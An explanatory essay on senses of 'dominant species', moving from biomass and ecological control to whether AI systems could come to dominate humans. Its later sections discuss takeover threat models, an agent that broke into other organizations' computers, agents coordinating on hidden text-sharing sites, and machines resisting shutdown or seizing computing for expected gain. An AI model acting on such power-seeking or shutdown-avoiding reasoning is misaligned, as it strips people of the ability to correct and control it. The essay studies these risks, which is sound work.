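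Cattle alone make up 38 percent of mammal mass, slightly more than humans, so under the half-of-the-total rule the dominant mammals are cattle and humans, with cattle first. But people decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they die, so nobody concludes that cattle run the world. Adding livestock to the human total makes sense only as a measure of how much mass humans control, which is not a pure measure of abundance.

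Human dominance among mammals, measured by weight, is also recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where much of the research was done.

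### Human impact

Humans have affected other life far out of proportion to their total mass. Bar-On and colleagues report that the mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilization began. *Circling the drain* adds that people have altered 70 percent of the land where plants could grow.

Ecologists also estimate how much of each year's plant growth humans take. They subtract the growth left for other species from the growth the land would produce without people. If a hectare would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter as forest but grows only 7 as a wheat field, and people harvest 5 of those, 2 tonnes are left for other species, so humans have taken 8 of the potential 10. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann et al., 2013) estimated that humans took 25 percent of potential plant growth on land in 2005, up from 13 percent in 1910. The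 population nearly quadrupled over that period, so the amount taken per person fell.

The mass of buildings, roads and other human-made objects in use has grown even faster. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham and colleagues (2020) estimated that it was about 3 percent of the mass of living things in 1900 and equalled it around 2020, at roughly 1,100 gigatonnes. Their estimate for living things fits the 2018 census, because about half of dry plant matter is carbon. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* uses the same conversion to compare American buildings and infrastructure with plants. But Elhacham and colleagues' comparison excludes the water in living things, which would still have far outweighed human-made objects in 2020 if it were included. Weight is also a crude guide to impact, since a tonne of concrete in a dam affects its surroundings far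 more than a tonne in a cellar wall.

Another measure of dominance is biomass movement, which *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) calculates by multiplying the mass of animals by the distance they travel. About 2 million Arctic terns, each weighing around 100 grams, fly from pole to pole and back every year, for a total of about 16 million tonne-kilometers. The great migration of the Serengeti, with over a million wildebeest, gazelles and zebras, is comparable to the travel for one Hajj or one soccer World Cup. Milo and colleagues calculate that humans move about 40 times as much biomass as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Marine animals still move more than humans, although fishing and whaling have halved their total since 1850.

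Community importance gives a rough idea of how disproportionate the human effect is. Loiselle and colleagues use a version of the index that divides by t_A + t_B instead of t_A. If the feature is plant mass, which is 450 gigatonnes of carbon with humans and about 900 without them, and the human share is 0.011 percent, the score is about −3,000. People reduced plant mass with the help of crops and livestock, which arguably belong in the human share. Adding crops, which contain about 10 gigatonnes of carbon, raises the share to nearly 2 percent and changes the score to about −18. These scores rest on a comparison with the past, not a removal experiment, but both are far outside the range from −1 to 1 that would indicate a proportionate effect. In ecologists' terms, humans are closer to a keystone species than to a dominant one.

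One reason for caution is that the mass of animals in the distant past has to be estimated. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that wild grazing animals were probably more numerous than the usual estimates assume. If so, humans have had a larger effect on wildlife than those estimates suggest, but the total mass of mammals has grown less. Another reason is that causing the most change is different from being the most necessary to other species. If all plants died, nearly all animals would soon follow, whereas most wild species would do well without humans.

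### Whose wishes prevail

To test for control instead, we can look at cases where humans and another species need the same thing but cannot both have it, and see which of them gets it. Land is the most common example. In Kenya's rangelands, livestock and wild animals need the same grass and water. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that between 1977 and 2016 the number of sheep and goats rose by 76 percent, while 18 common wild species declined by an average of 68 percent. Populations of warthogs, elands, impalas and several other species fell by between 72 and 88 percent.

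These figures fit the view that herders' needs prevailed over those of wildlife but do not prove it, since drought or disease could have contributed. The number of cattle fell by 25 percent, so the herders did not get everything they presumably wanted.

Cases where a species' fate changed because people changed their minds are better evidence of control. Whalers reduced the great whales to a small fraction of their former numbers. After most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, several species began to recover without any change in their own behavior. Greenspoon and colleagues find a moderate increase in the mass of wild marine mammals in recent decades. Similarly, gorillas still have some forest largely because people have decided to leave it to them or have not yet wanted it.

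Humans do not always win even against large animals. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to drive emus off the wheat farms of Western Australia, though fences and bounties later worked better. Humans often lose to small organisms that breed quickly. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria parasites kill about 600,000 people a year, despite more than a century of efforts to stop them. *The global burden of pathogens and pests on major food crops* (Savary et al., 2019) estimates that pests and diseases destroy more than a fifth of the world's wheat and maize and about 30 percent of its rice. Smallpox, declared eradicated in 1980, is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

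We can test whether humans dominate a species, even a parasite that has no wishes, by asking whether people can stop it when they try. Humans clearly control gorillas, whales and wildebeest. They only partly control rats and locusts, and have much less control over mosquitoes and the parasites that mosquitoes carry.

### A species that is its own worst enemy

The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander used "dominant" in another sense. He proposed that early humans became so "ecologically dominant" that they turned into "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) made this into a definition in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. A species is ecologically dominant to the extent that its own members have more effect than cold, hunger, predators and disease on which individuals leave offspring.

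By this definition, a species can spread widely without being dominant. Kudzu, a fast-growing vine, and the viruses that cause the common cold are both very successful, but pressures from outside the species have mostly shaped them. Lions and eagles have little to fear from predators, but hunger and disease may still affect them more than other lions and eagles do. Antlers, however, are a small sign of ecological dominance, because they evolved for fighting rival males.

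Flinn and colleagues use the idea to explain why the human brain grew by more than 250 percent in less than three million years. Many other animals hunt, live on savannas and went through the same climate changes without similar brain growth. Early humans probably didn't live in larger groups than other apes, either. In Alexander's account, tools and weapons protected them from the usual dangers, so success came to depend on dealing with other people, who formed alliances, broke them and deceived each other. People had to be cleverer than their rivals, so each improvement raised the standard for everyone else. Most evolutionary races of this kind soon reach a limit. Male guppies with larger, brighter tails, for example, attract more females but also more predators. Flinn and colleagues see no comparable limit on the complexity of human alliances.

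In *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, Geary (2020) defends the hypothesis by pointing to human migrations and the extinctions of large animals that followed. People who entered a new region had plenty of food at first and little reason to compete. As their numbers grew, each person's share shrank and people fought over what was left, until the population crashed and the cycle began again.

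Alexander thought that people first learned to cooperate in hunting, which prepared them for conflicts between groups. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, uses a mathematical model to argue that cooperation in fighting more plausibly came first, although he says that this still needs evidence. If he is right, other humans were already a serious danger before people became good at hunting large animals together, which makes it less likely that mastery of nature started the process.

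Disease also limits how far the hypothesis applies. Malaria has been deadly enough to make the sickle-cell gene common in parts of Africa, because one copy gives some protection even though two cause a serious illness. Alexander allowed for this by restricting his claim to the evolution of the human mind and social behavior. So even if he was right about the mind, parasites may have remained the main hostile force shaping the evolution of the immune system and the blood.

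Ecological dominance in this sense doesn't require power over any other species. Deer on an island with no predators, little disease and plenty of food could qualify if stags' fights over mates decided which of them left offspring, even if the deer had no power over the island's birds.

### When the familiar sentence is true

"Humans are the dominant species" is false if it means that humans make up a large part of life on Earth. Among mammals it is half true, because humans make up a large share of the total weight but cattle make up slightly more. It is true if it means that humans cause more change than any other single species today. It is also true if it means that humans control large animals, which is probably what most people have in mind, but humans do not control living things in general. It may also be true in Alexander's sense, which concerns the forces that shaped the human mind.

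Humans have never been dominant by abundance in the living world as a whole, so a prediction that they will lose their dominance must be about impact or control. They could lose either without declining in number.

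## How can dominance be judged for things that neither eat nor breed?

Machines have no offspring and consume none of the year's plant growth, so ecologists' measures of dominance need substitutes. Energy use can stand in for abundance. Impact can be judged in almost the same way as for living things, since a dam can alter a river as thoroughly as beavers do. Control is harder to judge because it means achieving one's aims, and it isn't obvious that machines have any.

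### Energy in place of abundance

Counting machines doesn't help much, because the same running model can count as one individual or as a million. Energy is a better measure, since every machine needs it. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World consumption that year was 28,200 TWh and should reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, by the forecast in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the agency's November 2026 projection for data centers in 2030, which is 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. The shares are:

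- 2025: 485 ÷ 28,200 = 0.017, or 1.7 percent
- 2030: 1,000 ÷ 33,600 = 0.030, or 3 percent

AI accounts for only part of this. The IEA expects facilities built for AI to triple their electricity use by 2030, making up about three quarters of the total increase. These projections imply that these facilities used somewhat less than 200 TWh in 2025, under 1 percent of the world's electricity. For comparison, a human body runs at about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people use roughly 7,200 TWh a year to stay alive.

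Data centers would still be subordinate users of electricity in 2030 under the rule that classed grasses as dominant above 5 percent and subordinate between 1 and 5 percent. But passing 5 percent would not put data centers in charge of anything. Cars, power stations and air conditioners also use a lot of energy, and nobody thinks they are in charge. The world's cars burn around 20 million barrels of oil a day, so they use as much energy in about two weeks as data centers use in a year. A coal-fired power station burns two or three units of energy for every unit of electricity it sends out. Curs de Guvernare's *AIE* (2026), a Romanian report on the IEA's November outlook, puts expected growth in cooling demand by 2035 at 1,700 TWh, more than data centers' total projected use in 2030.

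Energy use is a better measure of dominance for living things than for machines, because an organism uses its energy to survive, grow and reproduce. A grass that captures more sunlight produces more grass, whereas a data center uses its electricity to handle customers' requests and expands only if its owner pays to extend it. A machine could also be powerful while using little energy. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, so a system that decided who got loans or hospital beds might need very little.

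### Impact and control

Planners have laid out cities around cars, and crashes kill more than a million people a year, but we attribute these effects to the people who build, buy and drive cars. The estimates of human impact on plants likewise include forests cleared with chainsaws and tractors, because people decided where to use them. A data center's effects count as human impact for the same reason. If robots cleared a forest for their own purposes, the same loss of trees would count as the impact of machines. We therefore have to determine whose purposes machines serve before we can measure their impact.

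Control raises a similar difficulty, because a machine may have no desires. But it can keep working toward a target, as the imaginary system that ran every dam and port did, and this conflicts with what people want whenever the target rules it out.

Three tests work better for machines than asking whether people can stop them: whose purposes the activity serves, whether people can still reverse the decision to delegate it, and whether the machines could keep themselves running without human work. Asking whether people could stop them was enough for malaria parasites, which have no wishes either, but it is too crude for machines. People cannot stop a hurricane, yet a hurricane is not dominant, and they could be able to stop an AI system and still obey it in everything.

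### Whose purposes?

One way to tell whose purposes a system serves is to see who can change its target. Suppose a delivery company's software plans routes that save fuel. If the managers decide that speed matters more, engineers change the target and the vans take different roads. The software serves the managers' purposes, so any drivers who hate the new routes disagree with the managers, not with the software.

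It isn't enough that a human once chose the target. Engineers set the target for the dams and ports, but thirty years later the towns wanted a different one and could not get it. By then the system served the purposes of people who had retired or died. The OpenAI agent that broke into other organizations' computers is a mixed case, because people set its task but nobody wanted the break-ins.

Machines could also be in charge while serving people well. Elon Musk has long predicted that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). A Labrador's owners may spend a lot of time and money on its happiness, but they also decide whether it has puppies. Good treatment therefore doesn't show that humans have kept control. A better test is whether humans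 could overrule the machines about what is good for them.

### Can people take the decision back?

British monarchs still have the legal power to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has used it since 1708, and a monarch who tried would probably lose the power or the throne. People could lose their authority over machines in the same way, without any change in the law.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes how this might happen. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers has to use one too. The advice is consistently good, and much of it is too complicated to check, so the executive's job shrinks to approving it. No one seizes control, but any executive who stops approving the advice loses business to those who continue.

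A decision is reversible in practice only if someone notices that it was a mistake, has the means to undo it, and can manage until a replacement works. The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that people will fail to notice mistakes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Officials would keep their posts but would not know when to object.

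Lawmakers have concentrated on the means of shutting AI down. Proposed legislation includes a mandatory "kill switch" for risky AI, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* could be a good idea. But a switch is of little use unless people's reserves last until they can replace what the system does. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply, the reservoirs can keep the taps running for three days without it, and new operators need eighteen months of training. The mayor can switch the system off at any moment, but the city would run out of water long before new operators were ready. If the city keeps forty trained operators on its payroll, the same switch gives the mayor real power, because they can take over before the reservoirs run dry.

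People who can't do without an AI system keep control if they can change what it does, as farmers can change which wheat they grow. But the system might resist. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch and answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them. *Keep The Future Human* goes further, comparing a person in charge of superintelligent AI to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern could not direct the company even if the bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. The argument appeals to Ashby's law, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways of varying.

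That is a demanding condition for steering everything a system does, but people often need much less control. A passenger can stop a train by pulling the emergency brake without knowing anything about the engine. The fern comparison becomes convincing only if the system works around attempts to stop it, and then the problem is its resistance, not its complexity alone.

### Could the machines keep themselves running?

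AI has come closest to maintaining itself in software. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Making hardware still depends on people, though some of the work is automated. Mining companies in Western Australia have used driverless trucks for more than a decade, and carriers on overhead rails move silicon wafers through chip factories. But people repair the trucks and maintain the machines that print the chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs tens of thousands of people.

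The supply chain is also long and easy to interrupt. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Gas turbines are scarce, and some power equipment depends on materials from a few producers, mainly in China. These shortages show how many separate industries the machines would have to run, but they don't prove that human work is indispensable, since a fully automated industry could have shortages too.

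Machines' self-sufficiency is better judged by how long they would last if all human work stopped tomorrow than by how much of the work they can do. If making and powering a server takes a thousand steps and machines can do 990 of them, production still stops when people refuse to do the other ten. Today's machines are nowhere near self-sufficient. Most data centers would lose power once fuel deliveries ended or a fault shut down the grid, probably within days or weeks. If one had its own solar panels and batteries but lost 15 percent of its working servers each year, with nobody to replace them, about 44 percent would be left after five years and 20 percent after ten.

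Machines could dominate people without being self-sufficient, as humans dominate the livestock they depend on. But as long as machines need human labor, people can withhold it. That threat works only if enough people act together, which dictators have often managed to prevent. Self-sufficient machines would not face that threat, and only they could outlast humanity.

### Corporations and states

Corporations and states don't eat or breed either, and they have had power over people for centuries. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. Such institutions own property, outlive their members and pursue aims that few of those members would choose alone. Keep The Future Human points out that companies set up to make a profit also come to seek political influence, keep secrets and undermine research that shows their products are harmful.

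If dominance is judged by control, states dominate individuals, because a person who defies a state usually loses. Yet nobody concludes that states have displaced humans, because states consist of humans and depend on people who can refuse to carry out their orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament.

*Keep The Future Human* predicts that people will be no more able to turn off the AI systems in charge than to turn off oil companies or the internet. The US government broke up Standard Oil, the world's most powerful oil company, in 1911, but oil consumption kept rising. It was far easier to reverse one company's power than people's dependence on what it sold, and the same may be true of AI.

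AI could also change corporations and states themselves. A company staffed entirely by AI agents would keep its owners and legal form, but it would no longer have employees who could refuse an order or report it to a newspaper.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported that some people at Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. They argue that people ought to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, they say, if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to give it control. Executives at rival companies had objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

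Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions than democracies make, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination in exchange. He said the same of government by AI. He accused the report of confusing government by AI with the more ordinary use of AI to complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had mixed views on automating tasks, because it can save lives but also eliminate jobs, and he would limit how far AI builds its own successors without supervision. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

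Amodei's distinction answers the argument from self-driving cars. A passenger has chosen the destination, and nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, so statistics can show that the machine drives better. In politics, people disagree about the goals. Whether a country should spend its money on pensions or schools depends on what its citizens want, so a safety record can't settle the question.

The distinction between completing a task and governing is harder to apply when tasks add up. A self-driving car has to trade off its passenger's time against a pedestrian's safety. One car doing this is completing a task. But if a single system drives every car in a country, its trade-off has as much effect as a traffic law, even though no parliament has voted on it. A task begins to turn into government when completing it means settling conflicts between people who have not agreed on how to settle them.

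Amodei accepts that some cases are hard and does not want any single decision-maker to resolve them. Society, governments, companies and individual customers would each decide some. This protects people from a central authority with bad judgment, but it also means that nobody decides how much to delegate in total, just as nobody decided that Europe should lose most of its forests.

### Four cases

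| Case | Whose purposes? | Can people reverse it? | Self-sufficient? | Are machines dominant by control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's data centers | Their owners' and customers' | Yes, at a high cost | No | No |
| A largely automated army under a government | The government's | The government can, but citizens may be unable to | No, unless industry is automated too | No, but a few people may dominate the rest |
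| An economy run by AI under elected officials | The voters', if officials can still change the targets | In law, yes; in practice, only with reserves and trained people | Possibly | Depends on whether officials can overrule it |
| Machines that no human can overrule | Their own, or ones that people can no longer change | No | Perhaps not at first | Yes |

The automated army shows that people can lose power without machines gaining it. Its robots would fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse, so the government would need fewer people's consent. Military rivalry could then weaken the government's own control. Mills reports that Amodei has said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first, though Amodei stressed in his reply that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for such weapons. A government that armed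 itself for this reason could not safely disarm alone. If battles moved too fast for its generals to do more than approve each recommendation, their authority would resemble the monarch's power to refuse a bill.

In the economy run by AI, dominance can be judged by what happens after an election. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions a possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles "derived from human values", as Mills notes. Suppose voters in such an economy elect a party that promises more rural hospitals and slower growth. The voters are in charge if the system changes its plans, but not if it predicts that the change would cause shortages and officials give in because they can't check. The prediction might be true, and human advisers also give ministers unwelcome advice, but ministers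 can ask other advisers, and sometimes they ignore all of them and find out what happens. Officials who had never overruled the system would not know whether they could.

Machines that nobody could overrule would be dominant even if they were kind, used little electricity and still needed people to repair them. Their need for repairs would make their dominance less secure, since a general strike might end it.

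### Where the boundary stays vague

No exact point separates an official who usually takes a system's advice from one who always has to. The harm from taking authority back from the system also rises gradually, from an inconvenience to a recession to a famine, and a society might accept a recession but not a famine. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not say where to draw the line on self-improving AI, and the line between completing a task and governing is no clearer.

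This vagueness does little harm to descriptions of the world. "Adult" is vague too, but people still know that a toddler is not one. Similarly, today's data centers are clearly not dominant, and machines that no human could overrule clearly would be.

The vagueness of "dominant" can do harm when people have to decide when to act. Each further delegation to machines may be small and sensible, but if everyone waits until machines are undeniably dominant, it will be too late, because dominance here means that people can no longer reverse the delegation. Countries deal with the vagueness of "adult" by choosing a birthday, usually the eighteenth, which is arbitrary but clear. They could set similar limits for AI. A law might require every public service that AI runs to operate under human direction for one week a year, and forbid further delegation in any service that failed. One week is also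 arbitrary, but a water company with no operators left would find out while there was still time to train some.

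## Does greater intelligence lead to dominance?

Greater intelligence can make dominance possible, but machines that outthink people will dominate them only if the machines act on goals that conflict with human ones and people fail to stop them. The short form of the second species argument leaves out these conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and called it the gorilla problem. Gorillas now survive largely where people let them, because a related species became more intelligent. Russell, as quoted by AI Impacts, asks whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with far more intelligent machines.

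### The premises the short version leaves out

The version that AI Impacts lays out runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans prevail over other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI will come to have greater cognitive abilities than humans.
3. Therefore humans will lose control of the future to AI.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise explains how one species gained power, and others with the same ability might use it differently. In the early 1400s the Chinese admiral Zheng He reached East Africa with a far larger fleet than Columbus later commanded. China had the ships to found an overseas empire but did not, because its emperors had other goals.

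The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an even shorter version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024): AIs would be like a second, more powerful species, and that is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump, a thought that makes a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. In a footnote, he says that given more time he might add that people could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests. He also says the popular comparison with aliens on their way to Earth is flawed because people get to build the AIs.

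Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, also thought that the short version relied on vague concepts. He defended a longer one, which says that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
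3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
4. Such AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

A hypothetical AI that designs vaccines better than any human shows why the argument needs all four. If it hands over a formula and waits for the next request, it is very capable but pursues no goal of its own. If it sets out to end infectious disease using only methods people approve of, it has a large goal but no conflict with them. If it wants to test vaccines on people by force, there is a conflict, but people lose control only if it can also override hospitals that refuse.

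Ngo expects AIs to pursue large goals because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behavior, and some of the resulting goals will grow in scope. He expects misalignment because human wishes are complex and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He judged each premise assuming that those numbered before it were true, and was most confident in the first, then the fourth, the third and the second. If someone gave the four premises probabilities of 90, 60, 70 and 80 percent, in keeping with that ranking, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30 percent. A person can therefore consider every premise likely and the disaster unlikely, although a 30 percent chance of a disaster this large would be alarming.

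The first premise now needs little defense. Smith wrote in February 2026 that AI would overtake humans as the most intelligent thing on the planet within a couple of years, and arguably already had. The dispute is now about the other three premises, and about whether intelligence is what made humans dominant.

### Intelligence among other animals

AI Impacts lists the objection that more intelligent animals are not generally more dominant. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. However, elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, so they have little to compete over. Animals whose interests clash are a better test, and they support the objection. Leopards kill and eat chimpanzees, which are cleverer than leopards. Rats flourish in cities while orangutans, which are cleverer, lose their forests.

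Some organisms have power over others without any intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it can make a dog aggressive and fill its saliva with virus, so that the dog's bites spread the infection. This method evolved over many generations, and the virus cannot work out a new one when people interfere. Louis Pasteur's vaccine first saved a bitten child in 1885, and in recent decades European governments have eliminated rabies from foxes across most of western Europe by scattering vaccine bait. Intelligence has not enabled people to eliminate the disease everywhere, and it still kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly where dogs go unvaccinated. But it did enable them to develop a vaccine within years, far faster than the virus evolved its way of spreading.

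This suggests a narrower premise. Small differences in intelligence matter little compared with teeth, numbers and speed of breeding, but a species that can invent new tools and plans has an advantage over all those that cannot. The premise also has to specify which abilities matter, since a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but has no power over people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell responds to a related claim by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not protected them. Ngo accounts for both cases by referring to the tasks through which humans maintain and exert control. These presumably include planning, persuasion, engineering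 and organizing large groups, but not arithmetic.

### Clever individuals or shared knowledge?

Humans may owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to what they learn from each other, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived there on fish and a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate nardoo without following all the steps, grew weaker, and died. They were no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked knowledge that those people had built up over generations.

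The timing of human expansion supports Henrich. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, yet in the 1850s wild mammals still weighed about as much as humans and their livestock combined. Improvements in individual brains therefore don't explain the growth in human power since then. Individual intelligence still matters, because no other ape can accumulate knowledge on anything like the human scale, but it seems to be only part of the explanation.

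This is a good objection to the claim that a single brilliant machine would automatically rule, but AI systems also share knowledge. Language models learn from much of what humans have written. Developers can copy everything a model has learned by copying its weights, whereas every child has to learn to read from scratch. Agents also pass information to each other while they work. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers traced OpenAI agents to simple text-sharing sites, where the agents had exchanged more than 100 messages, some to coordinate on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Between May and July, agents also made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help each other.

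Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs no smarter than people could also overpower them by working together in very large numbers. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it can afterward run many copies. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. Each copy then uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, so the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is also several hundred million, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

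Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, so he shows only that they might win. He considers the reply that a balance of power would protect people if many companies and governments had their own AIs. That would not help, he says, if the AIs all sided against humans, though it would help a great deal if they stayed loyal to different owners. Developers may have some influence over whether AIs unite. Ngo, in *AGIs as collectives*, points out that developers could encourage or discourage detailed communication between AIs during training, and might have to choose between making each AI cleverer and teaching more copies to cooperate.

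### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer parallel than gorillas to humans facing intelligent machines, because they were intelligent, made tools and were replaced by another intelligent species. Modern humans spread out of Africa into Europe and the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean). The two species overlapped there for perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years, and the Neanderthals had disappeared by about 38,000 years ago.

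Many explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance rely on some superiority of modern humans, such as a broader diet, better ways of getting food, or language and symbolic thought. Around this time, art became much more common, tools became more complex, and population densities in many places rose between two and ten times. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) describes a more general ecological reason to expect one species to disappear, the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species with exactly the same needs cannot coexist for long.

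Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked what would happen if neither Neanderthals nor modern humans had any advantage. In their model, bands of modern humans fill one region, Africa, and bands of Neanderthals fill the other, Europe and the Levant. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes over its territory. Occasionally, a modern human band from Africa gets a chance to fill a gap in Europe. The two species do not interbreed.

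Suppose Europe has room for 500 bands and one band of modern humans has just settled there. No band is better than any other, so each has a 1 in 500 chance that its descendants will eventually fill the continent. The newcomers will probably fail, but others follow them. If every arrival counts as a separate try, the chance that at least one of 2,300 arrivals succeeds is 1 − (499/500)^2,300, or about 99 percent. As long as migration runs in one direction, the model always ends with the extinction of the Neanderthals, because new migrants can replace modern humans who die out in Europe but no one can replace the Neanderthals.

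The model also fits the archaeological dates reasonably well. Assuming Europe could support 5,000 people in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman would reject the model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. When they let Neanderthals migrate to Africa as well, the species that started with the larger population still had a disproportionate advantage. If it started with twice the population, it was nearly four times as likely to survive.

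Kolodny and Feldman argue only that the Neanderthals' disappearance is not in itself evidence that they were inferior, which leaves open whether the two species were equally able. They also question the evidence from tools and art, because the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable in the period before the replacement, and advanced culture might have been a result of their meeting.

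Other research makes competition look even less important. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019) found that the ordinary problems of small populations could have wiped out the Neanderthals even if they never competed with modern humans for territory. Interbreeding may also have played a part, and *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes how repeated small immigrations of modern humans could have absorbed them. But *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates that their habitat had shrunk to similar lows about 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. The arrival of modern humans is the obvious candidate for what was different the last time.

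In their neutral model, Kolodny and Feldman assume that Africa had more people and that people moved north from there. If better tools or closer cooperation made modern humans more numerous or more mobile, superior ability would have contributed through population size or migration rather than through victories.

The Neanderthal case is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent species replace less intelligent ones, but it gives people little reason to feel safe. If the neutral model is right, a group can replace an equally able rival simply because its members keep arriving. New AI systems also keep arriving, but people can decide how many data centers to build, while Neanderthals could not stop migration out of Africa.

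### Do machines need a wish to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, they say, but AI systems did not evolve that way and will have whatever goals people set. They add that female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent, live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They also say that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

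They are right that intelligence does not create a wish to rule, but their animal examples concern rank within a group. Humans came to control gorillas because farmers and loggers wanted the land and timber where gorillas lived, not because humans sought rank over them. A machine could likewise take control from people without any interest in dominating them.

Russell's reply to LeCun relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not fear death. As Russell puts it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". The machine has a similar reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference. Natural selection might also make machines selfish, but instrumental convergence does not depend on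 natural selection.

The strength of this reason depends on the goal. Suppose another machine's task is to calculate the digits of pi. It can obey the rules, or it can try to seize other people's computers, which works half the time and otherwise gets it shut down at once. If its goal is the first billion digits and obeying the rules succeeds 98 percent of the time, trying to seize computers would cut its chance of success to 50 percent at best. But suppose its goal is as many digits as possible, and obeying the rules yields a trillion while a successful seizure yields a thousand trillion. If it maximizes only the expected number of digits, it does better by trying to seize the computers whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. This is why Ngo's second premise requires large-scale goals. Almost any goal gives some reason to seek power, but a modest goal gives only a weak reason,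 which a small risk of getting caught can outweigh.

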